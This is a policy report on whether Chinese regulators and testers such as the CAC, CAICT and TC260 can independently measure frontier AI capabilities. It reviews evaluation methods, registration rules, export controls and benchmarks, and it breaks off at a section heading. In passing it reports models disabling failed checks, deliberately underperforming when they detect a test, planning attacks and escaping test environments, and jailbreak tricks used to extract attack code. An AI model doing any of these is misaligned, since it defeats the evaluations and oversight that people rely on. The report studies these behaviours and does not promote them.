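# Whether Chinese state bodies can independently assess frontier AI capabilities

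## What counts as an independent assessment of an AI model?

Private or largely private firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, build China's strongest AI models. The Chinese state has a good deal of power over these firms, but to use it sensibly, officials need to know how strong the models are. They can measure this themselves or rely on what the firms tell them. If they rely on the firms, they may misjudge the models in either direction, because a company courting investors has reason to exaggerate and a company that fears new restrictions has reason to play its models down.

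The problem is most serious for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best performance reached anywhere at the time. One developer might gain a capability lead, a margin by which its best model, released or not, outperforms everyone else's. A government that relied on company statements could miss such a lead or be alarmed by one that did not exist.

A firm's statements about its model can differ from outsiders' measurements. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American firm Anthropic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept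 private. Z.ai was referring to standard public tests, so both statements may be true. But a government that had only Z.ai's statement would have overestimated the model's coding ability.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation measures the best performance that testers can get from a model. The best current manual is *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union produced through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member of the network. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows most of the steps in practice.

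The tester first decides what to measure and chooses tasks that measure it. Tasks that every strong model can solve are useless for ranking, and so are tasks whose answers a model may have seen in training. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of hard school-level mathematics problems, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A tester who used only those problems would have concluded that Z.ai had caught up, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private programming test, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

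Next, the tester needs the model itself. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with open weights, meaning that anyone with enough hardware could download the model's parameters and then run and test it. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported, to check that its copy was working properly. A badly configured copy performs worse without any visible fault, so a tester who skips this check can mistake a configuration error for a weak model.

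The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The Network advises testers to try such adjustments on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80% of them, and to take the reported score only from the rest, so that the method isn't tuned to the questions that determine the score. CAISI also capped each attempt at the programming test at a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, under a weighting that counts output most heavily. A larger cap, or more attempts at each task, might have produced a higher score.

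Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. A capability score is therefore best read as the minimum a model can do. It reflects a given amount of effort, and a better-equipped tester may get more out of the same model.

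Grading is simple when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program on hidden test cases. Testers often grade open-ended answers with an AI model, called a judge model, and the Network wants them to compare its grades with human grades on a sample. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes score well by looking up answers online or disabling checks they fail, and sometimes score badly by misunderstanding the instructions.

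The last step is comparison, because a score of 41.7% means nothing alone. One comparison is with people. For example, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete a simulated attack on a company network that British and American government testers use. The other comparison is with other models, for which CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve the same task about ten times in eleven. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 15 sets of tasks and judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which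 OpenAI had released some six months earlier.

A measurement could reveal a capability lead only if it included rival models' results from comparable tests. A body that examines each firm's model separately against a pass mark would not produce such a measurement.

### Capability and safety are different measurements

A safety evaluation tests whether a model refuses, avoids or is protected against harmful behaviour. Governments run many such tests, but the results do not necessarily show how powerful the models are.

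How often a model refuses malicious requests reveals almost nothing about what it could do if it complied. CAISI put 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. In a separate exercise, CAISI asked it to build working attacks using known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The refusals would have looked the same if GLM-5.2 had reached 5% or 90%.

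Refusals can also distort a capability test, because a model that declines a task scores the same as a model that cannot do it. CAISI therefore measured the American models' capabilities on versions with their outer safeguards switched off. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that proving a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it.

### What the tester has to control

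An assessment is independent when the tester, not the developer, controls access to the model, the tests, the grading, the staff and computing power, and the reporting. A government ministry that only approves a developer's own test results does not meet this standard.

A tester's access to a model varies in depth and duration. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels by depth. With black-box access, the tester can only send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the tester train it further on chosen material, which is especially useful for finding abilities that ordinary questioning misses. White-box access is unrestricted. Time is often short. The European Union's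 code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tester controls the tests if it picks the tasks and can keep them secret. It controls the grading if it holds the answer key, or if it chooses the judge model and checks that model's scores. A firm that controls either the tests or the grading can skew the result without changing the AI model being assessed.

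Staff and computing power are the expensive parts of an independent assessment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, and that outside testers often depend on a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recently used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

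Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been cut, which is a real safeguard, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), goes further, recommending that testers disclose enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it.

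For a state body, the essential requirement is only that its findings reach decision-makers without the firm editing them. A secret report can meet that requirement, although nobody outside can check the work. A tester's own government can also interfere. In June 2026, according to press reports, American officials told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations, though the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July.

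A tester can have some of the five and lack the rest. For example, a state institute testing a Chinese firm's unreleased model might write 400 programming tasks, show them to nobody beforehand and mark the answers with hidden test cases. The institute would then control the tests and the grading. But the model would stay on the firm's servers, and the firm would give the institute an account for five days, with a daily limit on use. Two engineers would do the work, and the firm could remove trade secrets from the draft report.

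Suppose the model solves 45% of the tasks. The institute then knows that whichever model answered through that account can do at least that well. It can't tell whether that was the firm's best model or a smaller one, or whether more attempts would have raised the score to 70%. All 400 tasks have now passed through the firm's machines, so the institute can't safely reuse them. If the firm deletes the passage about the daily limit, the ministry that oversees the institute will read 45% as a measurement of the firm's strength. A law compelling the firm to hand over the model would solve the access problem, but the institute would still have only two engineers.

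### Weights, services and models kept in-house

What an outsider can find out depends heavily on how the firm has made the model available.

An outside assessor needs no permission to test a model whose weights have been published. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test as often as their budget allows, train the model further, study its internal workings or remove its refusals, and the firm cannot see the test questions. The main limits are hardware and skill. A large gap remains, because published weights provide no direct evidence about any better model the firm has not released.

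Outsiders can reach many models only through the firm's own service, at least for a time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted. An outsider could ask questions and score the answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a public service can hide the full extent of a model's capabilities, and that usage limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Testers also have to trust that the service is delivering the full model.

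Early testing can show roughly how capable a model is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the model's weights. The two bodies ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The margin of error matters much less for a gap of that size than it would for judging whether Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of a rival.

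Outsiders can get access to an internal model, one that a firm uses or tests in-house and has not released, only if the firm grants it voluntarily or is forced to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models between March and June 2026. Outsiders without such access must rely on the company's account and whatever indirect evidence they can find. Even a sincere account can be open to dispute. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

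### The Chinese bodies involved

In China several arms of the state have a claim on these questions. None of them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models while also holding authority across the fields that such models touch. Their main roles are these:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and data, and runs the registration that public generative AI services must complete before launch.
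- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial policy and technical standards, and houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists among the country's main AI testers.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency and coordinates investment, including in data centres.
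- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) deals with intelligence and threats to state security.
- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, pursues cybercrime and enforces the rules on network security.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA) deals with the military uses and risks of AI, and has a separate channel for tracking commercial breakthroughs.

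## What does China's approval process for AI services measure?

The CAC is the only one of these bodies that every public AI service must deal with. Registration gives its officials real power over what reaches Chinese users, but they learn mainly whether a service avoids forbidden content, and very little about how capable its model is.

### Registration step by step

The legal basis for the approval process is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The independent researcher Hogue-Spears stresses in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the Measures regulate the service, not the model. They cover generative AI offered to the public in China, but not research or internal tools. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion attributes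 or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include ordinary chatbots. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Measures took effect, and by April 2025 firms had registered 346 services. A firm that builds a product on another firm's registered model goes through a lighter procedure with its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

The firm does most of the testing itself. It follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and came into force in November 2025. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, published in February 2024. Under the 2024 document, the firm writes three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each, puts the sampled questions to its service and grades the answers.

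| Question bank in TC260-003 | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out prohibited content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The test includes a bank of questions that the chatbot is supposed to answer, so a firm can't pass with one that refuses anything sensitive. This bank includes harmless questions on subjects close to the sensitive ones, such as Chinese history and the political system.

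The largest question bank has to cover 31 risks under five headings. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical advice. The firm also checks at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

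TC260-003 allows a firm to hire an outside assessor but does not require it, so the firm can itself write the questions, grade the answers and report the result.

The firm then sends its application to the provincial CAC office, with the self-assessment, the question banks and its list of blocked keywords. The provincial office examines the documents, tries out the service and passes the case to the central CAC, which does its own review before issuing a registration number. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were asking models from firms including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot long lists of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. Because officials choose these questions and judge the answers themselves, the state can check political content without relying on what the firm reports.

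The Interim Measures assign no step specifically to CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team. Its visible contribution is to standards and warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as one of two organisations under the CAC that released the 2025 edition of China's main AI safety framework. In March 2026 CNCERT also warned users about security flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. Its engineers may well help the CAC test services, since few others connected to the CAC have the skills, but that is an inference.

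According to Lawfare, firms that skip registration or whose models fail it can face removal from app stores, fines or suspension under the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026.

### Why a pass says little about capability

Suppose a firm registers two chatbots. One runs on a small model that can barely write a working program, and the other on a model that can break into a company's network. The firm gives both the same filter, which blocks listed keywords and forbidden subjects. Each chatbot might then refuse 97% of the questions it should refuse and 3% of the harmless ones, so the CAC would have nearly identical results for two models with very different capabilities.

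None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to hack, to help someone make a biological weapon or to act for long periods without supervision. TC260-003 does tell providers, in its general provisions, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it specifies no question bank or pass mark for these dangers.

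China also has a national standard for measuring general ability. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) sets out metrics for how well large models understand and generate material. A regulator could use these metrics to rank models, at least roughly. But firms don't have to report such a ranking in either the security assessment or the algorithm filing that Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires.

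The process could therefore reveal a capability lead only by accident. An official trying out a new chatbot might notice that it was unusually good, but the published procedure includes no step for recording how good it was or comparing it with the previous one.

### Whether this is already a release gate for dangerous models

Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing is better prepared than Washington for a Chinese model as strong at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In June 2026 the American government had to improvise. It ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for pre-release testing, used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. China has had a working procedure since 2023. Before launching a service, firms give the government the evidence it asks for. Hogue-Spears thinks the CAC would only need to add a few items to the existing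 filing to cover dangerous capabilities: disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, tighter control of changes after retraining, and conditions on who gets access.

The legal half of this argument is convincing, because the CAC can already stop a public launch and firms are used to waiting for its approval. But Hogue-Spears concedes that capability review would need new standards to define what triggers a review and what evidence a firm must file. Those standards would be difficult to write because they would have to set out a full capability evaluation. The American order at least called for a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Adding a disclosure form to the Chinese filing would give the CAC the developer's own description of its model, which an independent assessment is supposed to check.

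There is little sign that the CAC checks for such abilities informally. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* writes that the government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities", and notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came out without visible close scrutiny. This is weak evidence, because such scrutiny could easily happen in private. The same contributor says that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek quiet approval before releasing a dangerous model, for fear of a crackdown. Such conversations might give officials an early warning, but the information would still come from the developer.

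Unreleased models are a larger gap. The Measures cover only services to the Chinese public, so a firm could train a model well ahead of every rival and use it in its own research for six months without filing anything with the CAC. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that commits the government to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and evaluation. The article does not require developers to submit models for testing.

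### The safety frameworks of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has been slow to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has instead kept its influence through TC260, which updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. The framework addresses dangerous capabilities far more directly than registration does.

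Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, sorts AI risks into five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three factors that determine the level: the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Only the level of intelligence concerns capability, so a mediocre model that runs part of a power grid could rank above a brilliant one that a few researchers use in a laboratory. That is sensible if the aim is to manage harm, but a risk level cannot be read as a capability score.

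TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters worked under the CAC's guidance and included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) expresses noticeably more concern about what models can do than the earlier version did. It says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, and calls for vigilance about whether progress will exceed human foresight and control. A new passage describes agents that form an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task and then carry out the attack on their own. The framework also cites tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and broke out of the test environment.

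The framework warns that a model may deceive its evaluators or hide its real ability, and describes cases in which models detected a test and deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable result. It treats this as a threat to the validity of safety evaluations. It also acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The people drafting Chinese policy evidently understand why a tester cannot simply trust a model's behaviour or its developer's description.

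The framework is much vaguer about what anyone should measure. Its principles call for close tracking of AI trends, risk grading by the same three factors as in 2025, and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They don't specify any test, or any score at which a developer must stop or a ministry must step in. The framework also promotes regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can try new technology with some tolerance for mistakes. A sandbox could in principle give officials hands-on access to a model before launch, but the principles present sandboxes as a way to make room for innovation.

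The framework is also not compulsory, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who told state television that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise firms, in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A firm would be unwise to ignore a document written under its regulator's guidance. But the framework has no units of measurement, so the regulator can't use it to determine which of two models is stronger.

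### The group that would write the tests

If the CAC wanted to measure dangerous capabilities during registration, TC260 would be the obvious body to write the standard. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, to take over work that had previously shared a group with quantum computing and other new technologies. AI Safety in China lists its leaders:

- Zhou Bowen, the chair, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
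- Zhang Zhen, a vice-chair, comes from CNCERT.
- Wei Kai, a vice-chair, comes from CAICT, which runs a separate AI safety benchmark.
- Sheng Xiaobao, a vice-chair, comes from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
- Hou Yuanwei, a vice-chair, comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

The group brings together the regulator's technical arm, the industry ministry's testers, the police and a national security-testing centre, and is led by the head of a major AI laboratory. If Chinese state bodies were to agree on a common capability test, this group could plausibly do it. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

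TC260's early agenda for 2026 was more conventional. It covered the grading of AI applications by security risk, the maturity of AI security capabilities, services that imitate human companions, agent safety, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. The work on agents could lead to tests of what an agent can do unsupervised, but the list includes no test of hacking or biological knowledge. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people.

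Standards also take time. The content rules took about 21 months to go from TC260's technical document to a national standard in force, even though they covered matters that Chinese regulators had policed for decades. Nobody has settled how to test for dangerous capabilities, and the models may change several times while a committee drafts a standard. The CAC could move faster by issuing a technical document first, as it did in 2024, or by testing without a published standard.

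### Export controls and what they count

In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased. Officials from the NDRC also attended. Reuters learned of the talks from three people familiar with them (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The meetings show that ministries outside the CAC can raise the subject of unreleased models directly with the firms. The story does not mention any testing, and officials could have relied entirely on what the companies told them.

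At a roundtable in May, some Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would go through a security review, and firms would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public market or inside China. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) judged in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was converging on something similar. Such a system would need a way to assign models to tiers, and the most direct way would be to evaluate their capabilities.

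On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

The limits that officials and the press have described rest on several kinds of criteria:

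- **Size.** Models with more than 2 trillion parameters face restrictions, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).
- **Training data and users.** The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.
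- **Function.** The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI's help. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give both examples.

None of these is a measured level of performance. The functional entries come closest, since someone may have to judge whether a model's ability to find vulnerabilities counts as a restricted technology. A tester could settle this by experiment, but the published accounts include no score that would decide it.

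Parameter count appeals to officials because anyone with the weights can verify it without running tests, but it is a crude guide to capability. A firm that discovered a better training method might build the country's strongest model with 1.5 trillion parameters and stay under the size limit, while a less efficient rival with 2.5 trillion would need a licence. The limit would therefore be least useful when a firm pulls ahead through a new idea rather than size, which is the case that matters most here.

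Until the revised catalogue takes effect, firms have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Registration applies when a firm transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The exporter supplies all the main items on the form, which are the identities of exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The announcement does not list evaluation results among these items or provide for the ministry to test the model before accepting a registration.

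DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, soon used the procedure. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said both had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use. Some testing would have been possible in six days, since the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took about as long. But nothing in the article suggests that anyone tested these models, and developers can complete the form without testing.

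The draft would also allow much of the trade with little or no review. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For future open-source releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences that would let firms export more or less as soon as they report, according to 谢 and 黄. A firm would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not to sell foreigners access to it through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the model itself stays in China. A model that a firm shows to nobody would not be reviewed either, since the rules apply only when the technology leaves the country.

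## What can CAICT test?

CAICT, a Beijing research institute under the industry ministry (MIIT), regularly measures how capable Chinese and foreign models are and compares them, although neither the registration process nor the export rules require anyone to do so. It also runs a separate programme of safety tests. CAICT helps write AI standards, holds a seat in TC260's new working group and belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association.

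Much of CAICT's influence comes from its leading role in the AI Industry Alliance, which IAPS thinks probably gives it a good deal of sway over Chinese AI firms. CAICT runs its safety tests through the Alliance, which brings in the companies. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the Alliance's AI safety commitments, which CAICT drafted in 2024, and 18 had published examples of their practices, such as how they manage risks and protect data. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI safety governance, suggests that testing could in future confirm whether such disclosures are true, so presumably nobody had systematically checked them when the report was published.

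### Fangsheng, the test of ability

CAICT tests AI models' capabilities using a benchmark called Fangsheng, or FactTesting in English. By April 2025 it had run six rounds of tests on more than 200 open and closed models, about one every two to three months since the start of 2024. These figures come from Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal*. Baidu had a reason to publicise them, because the latest round had placed two of its models among the leaders in basic ability and reasoning.

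By December 2025 the leading models in the Fangsheng data included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 from the United States, and DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3 from China. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), a report on the AI industry, put the overall ability of the leading language models 30% above the level of a year earlier. It found the best Chinese models about equal to foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning. CAICT probably would not have published that finding if it existed only to promote Chinese industry.

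Fangsheng comes much closer to detecting a capability lead than anything in the CAC's procedures, because it compares rival models. If Moonshot released a model far better than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, the next round of testing would probably show it. CAICT wants officials to use the results this way. It says long-running benchmarks can provide data for setting and adjusting industrial policy, support regulators, and track changes in ability.

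CAICT acknowledges several weaknesses in such tests. Older question sets, such as MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, no longer test the limits of what models can do. Most tests still resemble written exams, and research on testing models in changing, realistic environments has barely started. Some developers cheat on leaderboards, and methods for detecting whether a model saw the questions in training are immature. Models used to grade answers have biases. CAICT also mentions developers who present another firm's model as their own, which testers can detect only if the original maker left a watermark. A firm that can do this undetected could presumably also submit one of its own weaker models under the name of its best.

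A Fangsheng score depends on elicitation too. CAICT's chapter on benchmarking does not state how many attempts each model gets, which tools it may use or how much computing power the testers spend on it. It also does not mention testing internal models.

For models on the market, though, CAICT can collect a lot of data with little more than a customer's account. It monitored 11 Chinese platforms that offered DeepSeek-R1 and found that the share of successful requests rose from 87% in February 2025 to over 99% in September, while the average wait for the first word of an answer fell from about three seconds to one. The same model can perform differently from one service to another.

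CAICT also awards graded certificates. In January 2025 it launched an evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The AI company SenseTime announced in *A First in China* that its model had received Level 4+, the highest rating, in the first round. The scale therefore cannot show whether a later model is much stronger than SenseTime's.

### How the AI Safety Benchmark narrowed in 2025

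CAICT and the Alliance published the first results of their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The benchmark has since grown to more than a million test items, which CAICT sorts into three broad areas: legal and political red lines, social ethics, and data security. More than 30 companies, universities and research institutes take part.

The first round was fairly broad and included categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which sound close to Western worries about AI systems that escape control. IAPS found a similar category on the Fangsheng platform and thought it seemed to check a model's answers for such appeals. That would not measure whether a model could seize power, because a model might ask for power in a chat without being able to seize any, and a very capable model might give a modest answer.

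In late 2024 CAICT tested how well nine multimodal models and seven language models resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that the model then follows. The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, when a model states something false as fact. According to CAICT's governance report, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of answers and multimodal models in more than 30%.

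Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, concluded in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. He withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. AI Safety in China took those tests into account but still found the results published in 2025 narrower than the original framework, because they covered only hallucination and the security of coding models.

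CAICT also tested individual models. It and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the full version of DeepSeek-R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, gave harmful answers three times as often when testers tried to coax them out.

### The coding-model study

CAICT's most substantial published safety study concerns models that write software. In July 2025, CAICT evaluated 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results on 24 November. CAICT warned that such models could make cyberattacks autonomous and widespread.

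The testers took code from real open-source projects, turned it into risky requests and added known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The resulting set had more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 13 methods of attack. It covered misuse, such as writing malware, and malfunctions, such as faulty code. AI Safety in China reports these results for the three types of task:

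| Task | What the model has to do | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Write a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes; models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks |
| Code to code | Rewrite existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explain existing code | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse lower |

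CAICT rated one of the 15 models a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. With 11 models rated medium or high, CAICT was evidently willing to give the country's best-known developers poor ratings.

The numbers show how well the safeguards worked. A user with no special skill could get working attack code about one time in three, and well-known tricks got past most refusals.

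The study provides less evidence about how capable the models are, because a successful attack depends on both willingness and skill. The chance of getting working attack code is *c* × *s*, where *c* is the chance that a model complies with a request and *s* is the chance that its code works when it does comply. A model that always complies and succeeds 32.7% of the time gives about the same result as one that complies 35% of the time and then succeeds in 93% of cases, even though the second is much better at writing attack code. A low-risk rating is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may be well protected or bad at programming.

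The 32.7% figure sets a minimum for ability, but it covers a group of models, so it cannot show which firm is ahead. It also doesn't measure how difficult the attacks were, because a short script that steals saved passwords and a new way into a well-defended network would both count as working attack code.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead tracks the difficulty of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It found that models could do apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This approach measures skill, and testers can repeat it on each new model. CAICT could have done something similar with all 15 coding models by training them further to stop refusing, then giving them increasingly hard tasks. AI Safety in China's account of the study doesn't mention such a test.

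The full results were published four months after the evaluation, though MIIT may have seen them much earlier. CAISI, by comparison, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release.

### Why loss of control ranked low

CAICT published the coding results together with a broader report on AI safety, which helps to explain its choice of tests. It proposed setting priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology behind it is:

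- High priority goes to severe and likely harms that current systems already cause.
- Leaks of data by chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because CAICT considers them likely but not very severe.
- Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, are a medium-to-low priority. CAICT regards the possible harm as very severe but unlikely in the near term.
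- Low priority might go to applications that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of these dangers.

The ranking makes sense for an institute that wants to reduce the harm AI is doing now, but it is a poor guide for detecting a capability lead. A model that has just moved far ahead of its rivals will have caused little harm so far, and the ranking may treat its most worrying abilities as distant. CAICT itself has observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

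### Version 2.0 and the tests of 2026

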